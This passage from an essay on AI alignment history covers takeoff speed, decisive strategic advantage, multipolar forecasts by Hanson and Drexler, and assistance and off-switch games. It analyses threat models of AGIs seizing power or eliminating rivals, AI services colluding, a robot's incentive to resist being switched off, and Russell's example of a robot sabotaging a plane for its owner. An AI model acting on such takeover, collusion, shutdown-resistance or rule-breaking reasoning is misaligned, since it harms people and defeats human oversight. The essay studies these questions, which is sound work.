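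Kokotajlo later concluded that his biggest mistake, which none of the critics noticed, was confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He explains the mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the world produces 100 a year. Its rivals need about three years to catch up. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

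Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

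He withdrew the argument but still thought a decisive lead possible. He thought a company would probably be able to gain one if it was doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He added that a company would not have to defeat the US government in a war if it could gain control of the government by lobbying and other means. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

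### Attack, defence and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first AGI could eliminate the second. In their simplest model, the first AGI finishes its takeoff and prepares an attack, while the second finishes later and prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if it is ready first:

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second AGI is 30 days behind, its defence will be ready on day 40, which is 20 days too late. If it is five days behind, its defence will be ready on day 15 and both AGIs will survive.

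The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result because the model gives both AGIs the same takeoff. This seems to contradict Bostrom only because the model treats the lag and the attack time as separate inputs. A takeoff that ended with a more capable AGI would shorten the time needed for an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein usefully consider defence as well. A lead that lets one AGI build a much better weapon may not matter if protecting against the weapon is quick and easy.

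They tentatively think that both the lag and the defence time are likely to be longer than the attack time, and that either alone would be enough to produce a single winner. Their evidence on defence comes mainly from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one weakness the defender has missed. They add that large investments may favour the defender, who can eventually find and fix most weaknesses.

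When the AGIs in the model can choose what to do, the first one almost always attacks unless it would lose a lot by failing. AGIs that don't know whether they are first, or that face several rivals, have more reason to defend themselves. These results assume that the AGIs seek power and want to remove anyone who might stop them. Humans never intervene in the model, so it cannot show how AIs loyal to rival governments would behave.

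### How far ahead the leaders were in 2026

By late 2026 the leading companies were very close, at least in their released models. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Such comparisons depend partly on timing, because a company can look months behind just before it releases its next model.

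The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and trail the leading models by some months. That lag is well within the range of the Cold War gaps Bostrom cites.

Public scores can't show how the leaders' unreleased models compare. Companies test and use new models internally before releasing them, so one company could be further ahead than its public models suggest.

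Progress is also much faster than a doubling every year, at least on software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (his colleague Eli Lifland). If the length doubles every four months, a developer with a six-month lead has a model that can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can, and a one-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.2. Neither advantage looks large enough to let the leader take over the world.

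Computing power has turned out to be a bigger constraint than Bostrom thought it had to be. He thought a small team might conceivably build the first self-improving AI, and that a program running on a personal computer could grow a thousandfold for a million dollars. The leading models of 2026 run in huge data centres, which is closer to the case in which he expected a slower takeoff. But hardware can also widen the gaps between projects. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to keep up.

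### Once AI does most of the research

Near-parity among released models in 2026 is fairly good evidence against the idea that one project would get years ahead before anyone else noticed, but much weaker evidence about what happens after the crossover. By Christiano's test, the takeoff has not got far, since world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that while progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress speeds up sharply, the first company to reach that point could soon be many years ahead, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

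Suppose two companies are one month apart, and each does research ten times as fast once its AIs take over the work. In the month when only the leader has sped up, it makes ten months of progress at the old rate. The follower then speeds up too and stays one month behind, like Kokotajlo's second car, but that month now equals ten months of progress at the old rate. With a fiftyfold speed-up, it would equal more than four years.

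Kokotajlo's correction would make the lead smaller if most new ideas were public. But automation could weaken that correction, because a company whose own AIs make most of its discoveries depends less on everybody else's. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, and how much of the resulting knowledge stays secret may matter more than who is ahead on a benchmark. Christiano described a similar possibility in 2014, writing that a sudden change in the importance of AI research could take a company from owning 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to owning 90 per cent. He thought this fairly unlikely, because people would probably see it coming.

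The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains a public model with about fifty times as much computation as GPT-4. Its later systems take over AI research and eventually make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, despite being slowed by a shortage of computing power for experiments. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about 13 years of ordinary progress.

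The size of OpenBrain's lead is an assumption of the story, and the real gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 was apparently smaller than the smallest lead in the story. OpenBrain also loses some of its lead when China steals one of its models. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal and design a joint successor. Even a scenario built around one dominant company can therefore have two superintelligences, which combine in much the way that Yudkowsky and Soares think possible.

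*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, challenges the idea of a decisive lead by pointing out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold. The United States would not automatically dominate China by getting there a week earlier. Dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, and if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good, China would be unlikely to lose its power. The analysis accepts, however, that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side had automated its research.

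Much then depends on how far AIs that do research can get without more chips. If they have plenty of ideas but must wait for experiments to run, adding a thousand more AIs will help little, and a rival with a similar amount of hardware should stay close. A short lead is worth far more if they can find large improvements by thinking, or by getting more out of each experiment. Nobody has yet seen a company's AIs do nearly all of its research, so we can't tell from the 2026 evidence which case is right. Given that evidence, though, Bostrom's lone small team seems a less plausible winner than one of a few very large companies, or the government that controls it.

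### What people did with the forecast

The idea of a decisive lead has influenced national strategy as well as research. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* connects Bostrom's concept with later arguments for racing to build powerful AI, whose proponents seldom use his term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In these arguments the winner is a country or an alliance, and the number of AIs it has hardly matters. Kokotajlo takes the danger of a race just as seriously but recommends the opposite policy. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed a plan called "AI 2040", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence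 by making their AI research highly transparent to each other.

Bostrom gave people a reason to work on scenarios other than the most likely ones. He thought private individuals could do the most good if governments took little notice of superintelligence until late, and suggested that activists might plan mostly for that case even if they expected governments to end up in charge. Someone who followed this advice could plan for a small project building one AI without believing that such a project would probably win, so a researcher's choice of problem doesn't reliably show what they expect to happen.

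A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, provides more direct evidence. Its author had for years believed in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", citing *Superintelligence*, and had drawn two priorities from that belief. The first was to get the top AI companies concerned about safety, so that whoever was closest to AGI would use the best alignment research available. The second was to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because humanity would get only one attempt. After becoming at least half persuaded that the takeoff would be slow and the world multipolar, the author had much less idea what to do. Commercial competition would make companies harder to persuade, perfect rigour seemed less necessary, and private interests might capture governments.

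Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who said he had a stake in the answer, replied that alignment research was a top priority in both worlds. Engineers can have a faulty system for years without knowing how to fix it. Even after somebody found a solution, it might take years or decades for every developer to adopt it. Byrnes also discussed the *alignment tax*, the extra time and resources needed to make an AI safe. A low tax makes it more likely that a careful project will win if there is going to be one winner, and that all projects will accept the tax if many are competing. Companies might accept 1 per cent more training time, but probably not a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of tests.

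The author agreed that technical work remained a top priority, but thought the changed forecast strengthened the case for research on neural networks over the abstract work on agents that MIRI had pursued. People would have more than one attempt and could learn from the systems they had. The author also thought the new forecast made competition between developers a bigger part of the problem. Byrnes acknowledged that a multipolar world would need some separate work, but most of the exchange was about how a developer could make its own AI safe and what it would have to give up to do so.

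## Hanson and Drexler: forecasts of many AIs and the research they called for

Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler both expected advanced AI to consist of many systems, and both wrote about what researchers should do as a result. Their recommendations are good evidence of what such a forecast leads people to study. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the forecast with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on a blog they shared. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

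### Why a small team would not outgrow the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. An investor would doubt this business plan, and Hanson asked why a small team with a self-improving AI should be any more believable.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these inventions did not seem to make his team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which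 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expected the same of AI. He distinguished a system's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the smaller parts and knowledge it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share enough standards to use each other's content, the whole industry could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. Leaks would also narrow the gaps between projects. In a summary included in the book, Kaj Sotala reports that Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

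Yudkowsky doubted that there would be an economy of specialised AIs, because human skills depend on so much shared machinery. He thought an AI that could do a biologist's research and nothing else was as implausible as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and neither could simply copy the other's thoughts. He therefore expected an AI's improvements to stay mostly inside that AI.

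Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve to take over the world. Hanson guessed that its capability would have to double about sixty times. Twenty deep insights, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its capability by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky expected that some years of work would bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would have to become between a hundred and a million times better to develop advanced nanotechnology. By that estimate, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough. The two estimates are not fully comparable, though, because Hanson was measuring something like economic output and assumed that an AI would need to match the world's whole population to take over.

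Each of them looks partly right in 2026. The leading models can translate, write code and discuss biology, which makes them closer to Yudkowsky's general-purpose mind than to a population of specialists. But AI developers share far more than he expected. Many use similar architectures, anyone can build on an open-weight model, and AIs can use ordinary English to pass much of their information to one another.

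Yudkowsky had another argument, which matters more for the choice of research. Even if AIs traded their improvements, humans could not install those improvements in their own brains, and would be "like a country that no one can invest in". The AIs might compromise with each other and destroy the biosphere together. He thought humans would be safe only if the AIs wanted to help them for their own sake. So by 2008 his case for alignment did not rest entirely on a single AI winning.

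### Relying on law

Hanson replied that AIs would need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he advised people to tolerate robots with a wide range of values as long as they were capable and law-abiding. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared the future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. The future would be so rich that people could live comfortably on even a small share of its income.

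*Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, attributes the fear of robots with different values to an ancient fear of strangers. It argues that humans have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, and that strangers need only be similar enough to us to use them.

A reader of the 2009 post objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Hanson could answer that the robots would obey out of self-interest, whatever their makers had taught them to value. But then humans would be safe only while the robots could not profit by excluding them from the law's protection, and states have often seized one group's property while still protecting everyone else's.

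Hanson's own forecast makes this worry harder to dismiss. He predicted that future societies would refuse to enforce rules that gave most of their income to a few "ancients" from an earlier era, but would probably respect more limited claims, such as rights to land or sunlight. Yudkowsky asked how the AIs would replace the old legal system. If they could overturn the large claims, it isn't clear what would stop them from reducing the limited ones.

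### An economy of emulated people

Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would probably be *emulations*, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) uses mostly standard economics to describe a world full of them. Like the digital workers in Bostrom's book, ems are easy to copy and earn barely enough to keep running. A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans live off their investments. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which would feel like more than a thousand years to a typical em.

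This forecast includes an enormous number of AIs, but an em need not have a principal as an AI assistant does. It starts out with a human's wishes and works for pay. Engineers do not have to teach it what people want, which removes much of the alignment problem, and the interesting questions concern wages, copying and law. An em's values could still change. In the debate, Hanson suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at dying if other recent copies of them were still alive, which did not seem terrible to him.

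Hanson's relative lack of interest in alignment therefore came from both the number and the kind of AIs he expected. Someone who expected just as many AIs, but built from scratch with unfamiliar goals, would have much more reason to worry about those goals.

Emulations would not guarantee many competing powers either. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, pointed out that humans could keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario only if they could control the ems. A government with an obedient em population could then use it to create a singleton. Hanson replied with a warning that treating a new technology as a total war can start such a war, because each side stops cooperating once it believes the other wants complete victory.

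### Hanson's case for waiting

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked whether "Friendly AI" was supposed to solve the problem of how the winners of an AI race would treat the losers, or the problem of AIs rebelling against their makers. Yudkowsky said without hesitation that it was the second, and described it as a mathematical problem "stripped of all social aspects".

Hanson's remedies for both were mostly social. Rival developers could buy shares in one another, so that they would all gain if one succeeded. He compared AIs to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show they can pay for any injuries. If developers needed insurance, their insurers would want the AIs tested and might slow development. Prediction markets could help developers agree on how serious the danger was.

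Researchers could study all of this without knowing how to give an AI a goal. But insurance works poorly against the disaster Yudkowsky had in mind, since nobody would be left to make a claim, and an insurer that expected to be wiped out too might charge too little for the risk. Hanson thought the main danger was that some developers would underestimate the problem. Yudkowsky thought that even cautious developers would fail without new mathematics, because tests on a weak AI would not show what goals it would have once it was strong.

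Hanson later argued more directly about how much safety research to do, and when. In a 2015 grant proposal to the Future of Life Institute, *Detailed Description of “AI as Software Broad Analysis”*, he wrote that safety solutions should depend on context, because those that work in every context can be expensive. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he wrote that foom still seemed to him the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that time, yet almost nobody was evaluating how likely it was.

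Hanson recommended waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said researchers would understand the problem better later and could use their resources for something else in the meantime. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. In 2022, according to *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he compared concerns about AI to older fears that immigrants or the next generation would change society too much.

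Hanson's forecast therefore clearly affected how much alignment research he wanted. He was less successful at explaining why other people wanted it. A critic in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* points out that Paul Christiano and others worry about AIs seizing power even though they do not expect sudden jumps in progress.

Hanson's advice to wait also applied only for a time, because he thought work on control was most effective when it drew on experience with systems already in use. In 2015 there was little of that experience, but by 2026 millions of people were using AI agents and researchers could study the agents' failures directly. Someone who fully accepts Hanson's reasoning could therefore conclude that the time to wait is over.

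### Drexler's services

Whereas Hanson doubted that one project would leave the others behind, Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that the most capable AI would be an agent with long-range goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected it to be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. He used the name "comprehensive AI services" for a collection that could do practically anything, including develop new services.

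Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translator might need to know about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and its task would end when the text was finished. He saw no reason why such a system should want to protect itself or acquire more computers, however much it knew.

Suppose a hospital wants a service to plan its operating schedule. In Drexler's model, other services would build it roughly as follows.

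1. One service interprets the request and asks the hospital to clarify anything ambiguous.
2. Others suggest designs, using predictions of what people would approve or disapprove of.
3. Others train and test the scheduler.
4. Once the hospital is using it, others monitor its performance, collect complaints and build a better version.

The scheduler does not contain the system that built it. Drexler makes the same point about self-driving cars. A central developer can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and then send every car an update, so no car has to redesign itself.

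The services that do AI research can also improve one another. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Progress could then become extremely fast without any single system rewriting its own code. He thinks humans could leave much of the basic research to machines while closely guiding the applications, because someone has to decide what each application is for.

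This model has many AI systems and potentially as many principals as customers. Drexler rejected the forecast of a single agent, but he did not predict that power would be widely spread. He thought automated research was compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, so one company or government could own all the important services.

### The safety questions Drexler raised

Drexler thought that controlling what highly capable AI systems would do was relatively manageable, so he paid more attention to what people would do with them. Criminals could use powerful AI services, companies could build addictive products, and someone could use the services to create the kind of dangerous agent that the services made unnecessary.

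Drexler also called for technical research that could begin with existing systems. Researchers could train models to predict which actions people approve of, using the huge amount of evidence in news, fiction, law and advice columns. They could study when a combination of harmless services starts to behave like an agent, and how to prevent services from colluding, which he thought would be easy. He also wanted AI-based security strong enough to contain a superintelligent agent that nobody trusted.

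This programme still included research on agents. Drexler expected people to want some systems that plan and act in the world, so he thought it useful to learn how to give an agent a limited task and how to align its goals with human values. This work overlaps heavily with the single-system alignment research that his forecast might seem to make obsolete.

### Would people build general agents anyway?

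The main objection to Drexler is that a general agent would be more convenient and competitive than a collection of separate services. Someone who gives a whole project to one agent does not have to supervise dozens of services, and a company that lets its agent act without approval can move faster than one that checks every step.

Drexler answered that a collection of services able to create any new service would provide everything useful that a self-transforming agent could, and would be easier to build. He accepted that competition might force people to let AI make quick decisions in markets and on battlefields, but he thought quality mattered more than speed for strategic decisions. A system that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options to senior leaders, who would probably want to keep their authority.

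That seems plausible for a head of state with a staff of advisers, but less so for someone with a hundred routine decisions to make in a morning. People who don't have time to evaluate the AI's suggestions may approve whatever it suggests, which would leave them with authority they seldom use.

The agent systems of 2026 resemble Drexler's model in some ways. Developers usually train a model centrally and then run many copies whose parameters stay fixed while they work. Agents also divide work among themselves, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report. AI that does AI research works within a larger process that includes human staff and many separate tools.

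The resemblance is weaker inside the individual services. Drexler emphasised specialised systems, while the agents in a 2026 team may all be copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions. A model that schedules operations can often also write the code for its replacement, so the separation between a product and its developer depends partly on what people permit the model to do. Copies of one model can probably also collude more easily than systems with different designs and training.

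Users increasingly give agents broad tasks that take hours or days, along with access to their files and accounts. These tasks end, so the agents don't need long-range goals of their own. Still, for convenience, people have moved towards more general and independent agents than one would expect from Drexler's argument.

Drexler restated his model in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, after large language models had become the basis of many AI products. He still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. One model can play many roles in such a system, but safety then depends on whether the limits on each role hold.

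Hanson and Drexler both rejected the forecast of a single all-powerful agent, but Hanson favoured legal and economic institutions and wanted to postpone most work on control, while Drexler wanted technical research on bounded systems to start immediately. Some later researchers made cooperation between AIs with different owners the centre of their programmes, but neither man did. Hanson's and Drexler's choices of what to study depended on what kind of AI they expected and how much they thought anyone could usefully learn before it arrived, as well as on their expectation of many AIs.

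## Assistance games: one human and one robot

Drexler expected AI services to ask their customers what they meant. In 2016, three years before his report, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published a mathematical model of that kind of exchange, with one customer and one machine, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They were trying to correct two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, the technique for inferring goals from behaviour that Russell and Andrew Ng had described in 2000.

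The simpler fault is that the machine may adopt the goal it has inferred. A robot that sees a woman make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. The designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting her what she wants. The technique also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, which is a poor way to teach it. If she knew the robot was learning from her, she would show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot might ask what one of the buttons does.

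### The definition

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or assistance game, has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, and it stays the same throughout the game.
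- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- *P*₀, the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from *P*₀, a distribution both players know. At each step the players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both earn more if the robot finds out about θ.

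Games in which players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. The coordinator gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible value of θ, and tells the robot what to do. This turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker who is uncertain about part of the world, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. The coordinator needs to track only the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability the robot assigns to each value of θ, so an optimal robot can ignore the rest of the history.

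Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator is a mathematical convenience, since nobody can program a person to follow a rule. The simplification also relies on both players having the same reward. If a second person with different wishes joined the game, the players would no longer all want to maximise the same total.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

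The robot's best choice depends only on its average estimate of θ. If the average is *m*, 90 paperclips are worth 90*m*, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), and the mixed batch is always worth 50. The mixed batch is therefore best when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that expected her to act as if she were alone would learn only that θ was below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would fall to 0.25, and it would make 90 staples. She does better by making one of each, which shows the robot that she is close to indifferent. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of lecture slides, compares the totals for the first two rows below.

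| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| Two paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

She gives up two cents on her own turn and gains $4.10 on the robot's. This is worth doing for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At the lower limit, 92(1 − θ) = 51, so the 92 staples she gets if she starts with two staples are worth as much as the 51 pairs she gets if she starts with one of each.

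Once the robot expects her to behave like this, neither player can gain by changing strategy. The robot never learns θ exactly, but it nearly always makes the batch it would have made if it had known θ. It makes a different batch only when θ falls in one of two ranges near the limits, each about a tenth of a cent wide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching had a similar advantage in a simulation where a human steers a robot around a grid before the robot acts alone. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. A human who is trying to teach also visits the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots made better choices after watching the teaching routes than after watching the direct ones.

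### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used this approach in 2017 to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, explains how uncertainty about the goal can change the robot's incentives.

Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for his owner, Harriet. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so the average is +10. If he switches himself off, the value is 0. He can also tell Harriet his plan and wait while she decides whether to switch him off.

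There is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet would dislike the hotel, in which case she switches Robbie off and the value is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, with an average value of +30. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than booking at once. Robbie gains by leaving the switch alone because Harriet knows something he doesn't. If he were certain what she wanted, waiting for her decision would gain him nothing.

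Robbie also has less reason to wait if Harriet makes mistakes. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 5 on average, compared with 10 for booking the hotel straight away, so he should book it. Russell thinks a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human, as when a naughty two-year-old tries to switch off a self-driving car on the motorway.

The argument also holds only if the person who can switch Robbie off is the only one whose preferences count. If Robbie worked equally for Harriet and her employer, who was paying for the room, her approval would show only that the hotel was good for her. Robbie might then serve them both better by not asking her.

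### Where the two players came from

Russell traces his interest in inverse reinforcement learning to early 1997, when he talked with colleagues who studied how fruit flies and cockroaches move. They wanted to train a simulated insect by rewarding it for moving well, but they didn't know what a real insect was trying to optimise. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and uneven paving changed his gait, and he realised that his colleagues needed instead to work out the reward from the behaviour they already had. This research had one animal and one observer because it aimed to explain how an animal moves.

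Russell was already thinking about the consequences of very capable AI by then. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" But he writes that he became convinced only by 2013 that the issue belonged in mainstream AI research, long after he began working on inverse reinforcement learning.

The 2016 paper also draws on apprenticeship learning, in which a robot watches a demonstration and then does a similar task alone, and on the economics of principals and agents. In the economics, an employer has to give an employee a reason to do what he wants, because she has desires of her own. The paper points out that the robot in an assistance game has no separate desires, and goes wrong only because it doesn't know θ.

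Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears once in the paper, as a reference for the long-term importance of giving machines the right goals. The same paragraph mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants. The paper's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on how many AIs there will be. The Future of Life Institute was among the funders, so concern about advanced AI was probably part of the reason the work was funded, but that doesn't explain why the game has two players.

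Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier research on inferring the goals of several actors at once, and suggest extending their own model to a robot that serves a group of humans with competing objectives. They seem to have started with one human because even that problem was difficult.

Russell gives almost this reason in *Human Compatible*, where he calls one human and one robot "the simplest case". He adds that the human can stand for all of humanity and the robot for all machines, and that having several of either brings further complications. Treating the pair as stand-ins is harder to defend than choosing it for simplicity. One human can represent humanity only if people's disagreements don't matter for the problem, or if somebody has already settled them, as Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes was meant to do. One robot can represent all machines only if the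 machines aren't working against each other.

Russell takes the idea of a decisive lead seriously. He thinks a country that kept advanced AI to itself could outcompete any rival, and he agrees with Bostrom that national competition would draw effort away from the problem of control. But he concludes that countries shouldn't race, because they lose nothing by sharing human-level AI, and building it without knowing how to control it would harm everyone. He never offers the possibility of a decisive lead as a reason to study one robot. In the future he imagines, households across Berkeley buy domestic robots that share what they learn about people.

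### Russell's robot with many humans

Russell thinks the difficulty is deciding what a robot should do when it can't satisfy everyone. He doesn't consider differences in taste a serious difficulty in themselves. A robot in a vegetarian household has to predict that its owners won't want meat, but it needn't share that preference. He thinks machines could in principle learn a separate model of the preferences of each of the world's eight billion people.

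Russell concludes that robots must give some weight to the preferences of people other than their owners. In his example, Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general at the same time. Her robot, Robbie, is loyal to her and ignores everybody else, so he causes a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable for what Robbie does wouldn't help much, because a clever robot would take care not to get caught. Even a robot that obeyed the law would look for every loophole that helped its owner.

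In his Overcoming Bias review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson objects that Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson argues that if most people had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, much as people do now. Russell accepts that nobody would buy a robot that cared about all humans equally, so his alternative would need Robbie to favour Harriet to some extent. Hanson points out that any extra weight on Harriet's interests could still lead Robbie to steal for her.

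Hanson's first objection works well against the plane example, since the secretary-general would presumably have a robot too. It is less reassuring in general, because robots loyal to different owners would have to agree on what counted as cheating, and they could come into conflict even if each served its owner perfectly.

Russell prefers a robot that adds up everyone's preferences. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should give everyone equal weight, and he wanted to leave out sadistic preferences.

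The theorem also assumes that everybody has the same beliefs about what will happen. In work published in 2018, Andrew Critch, Nishant Desai and Russell found that without this assumption, the weights must shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true. Suppose Robbie is looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. If Robbie promises the cinema in case of rain and the beach in case of sun, both children are happy with the plan, because each expects to get their way. Robbie then follows the wishes of whichever child predicted the weather correctly. Critch, one of the best-known critics of single/single research, had thus worked with Russell on a robot with several principals before he wrote ARCHES with David Krueger.

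Russell's lecture slides cover these issues on a single page headed "One robot, many humans". The formal results on groups of people in his book also concern one decision-maker acting for all of them.

### Adding a second person to the paperclip game

Adding a second person changes the problem even if everyone agrees that the robot should maximise the sum of their values, because people can lie about their values. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, share the robot from the paperclip game. Each tells the robot how much a paperclip is worth to them, and it makes the batch with the highest total reported value. A paperclip is actually worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.2 to Ben, so a staple is worth 0.1 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben.

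| Ann's report | Ben's report | Robot makes | True value to Ann | True value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 90 paperclips | 81 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

If both are honest, the mixed batch has a total value of 100 and the paperclips have 99. If Ann exaggerates slightly, the paperclips appear to be worth 108, so she gains 31 and Ben loses 32. Ben can restore the mixed batch by exaggerating too, but the robot is then wrong about what both of them value.

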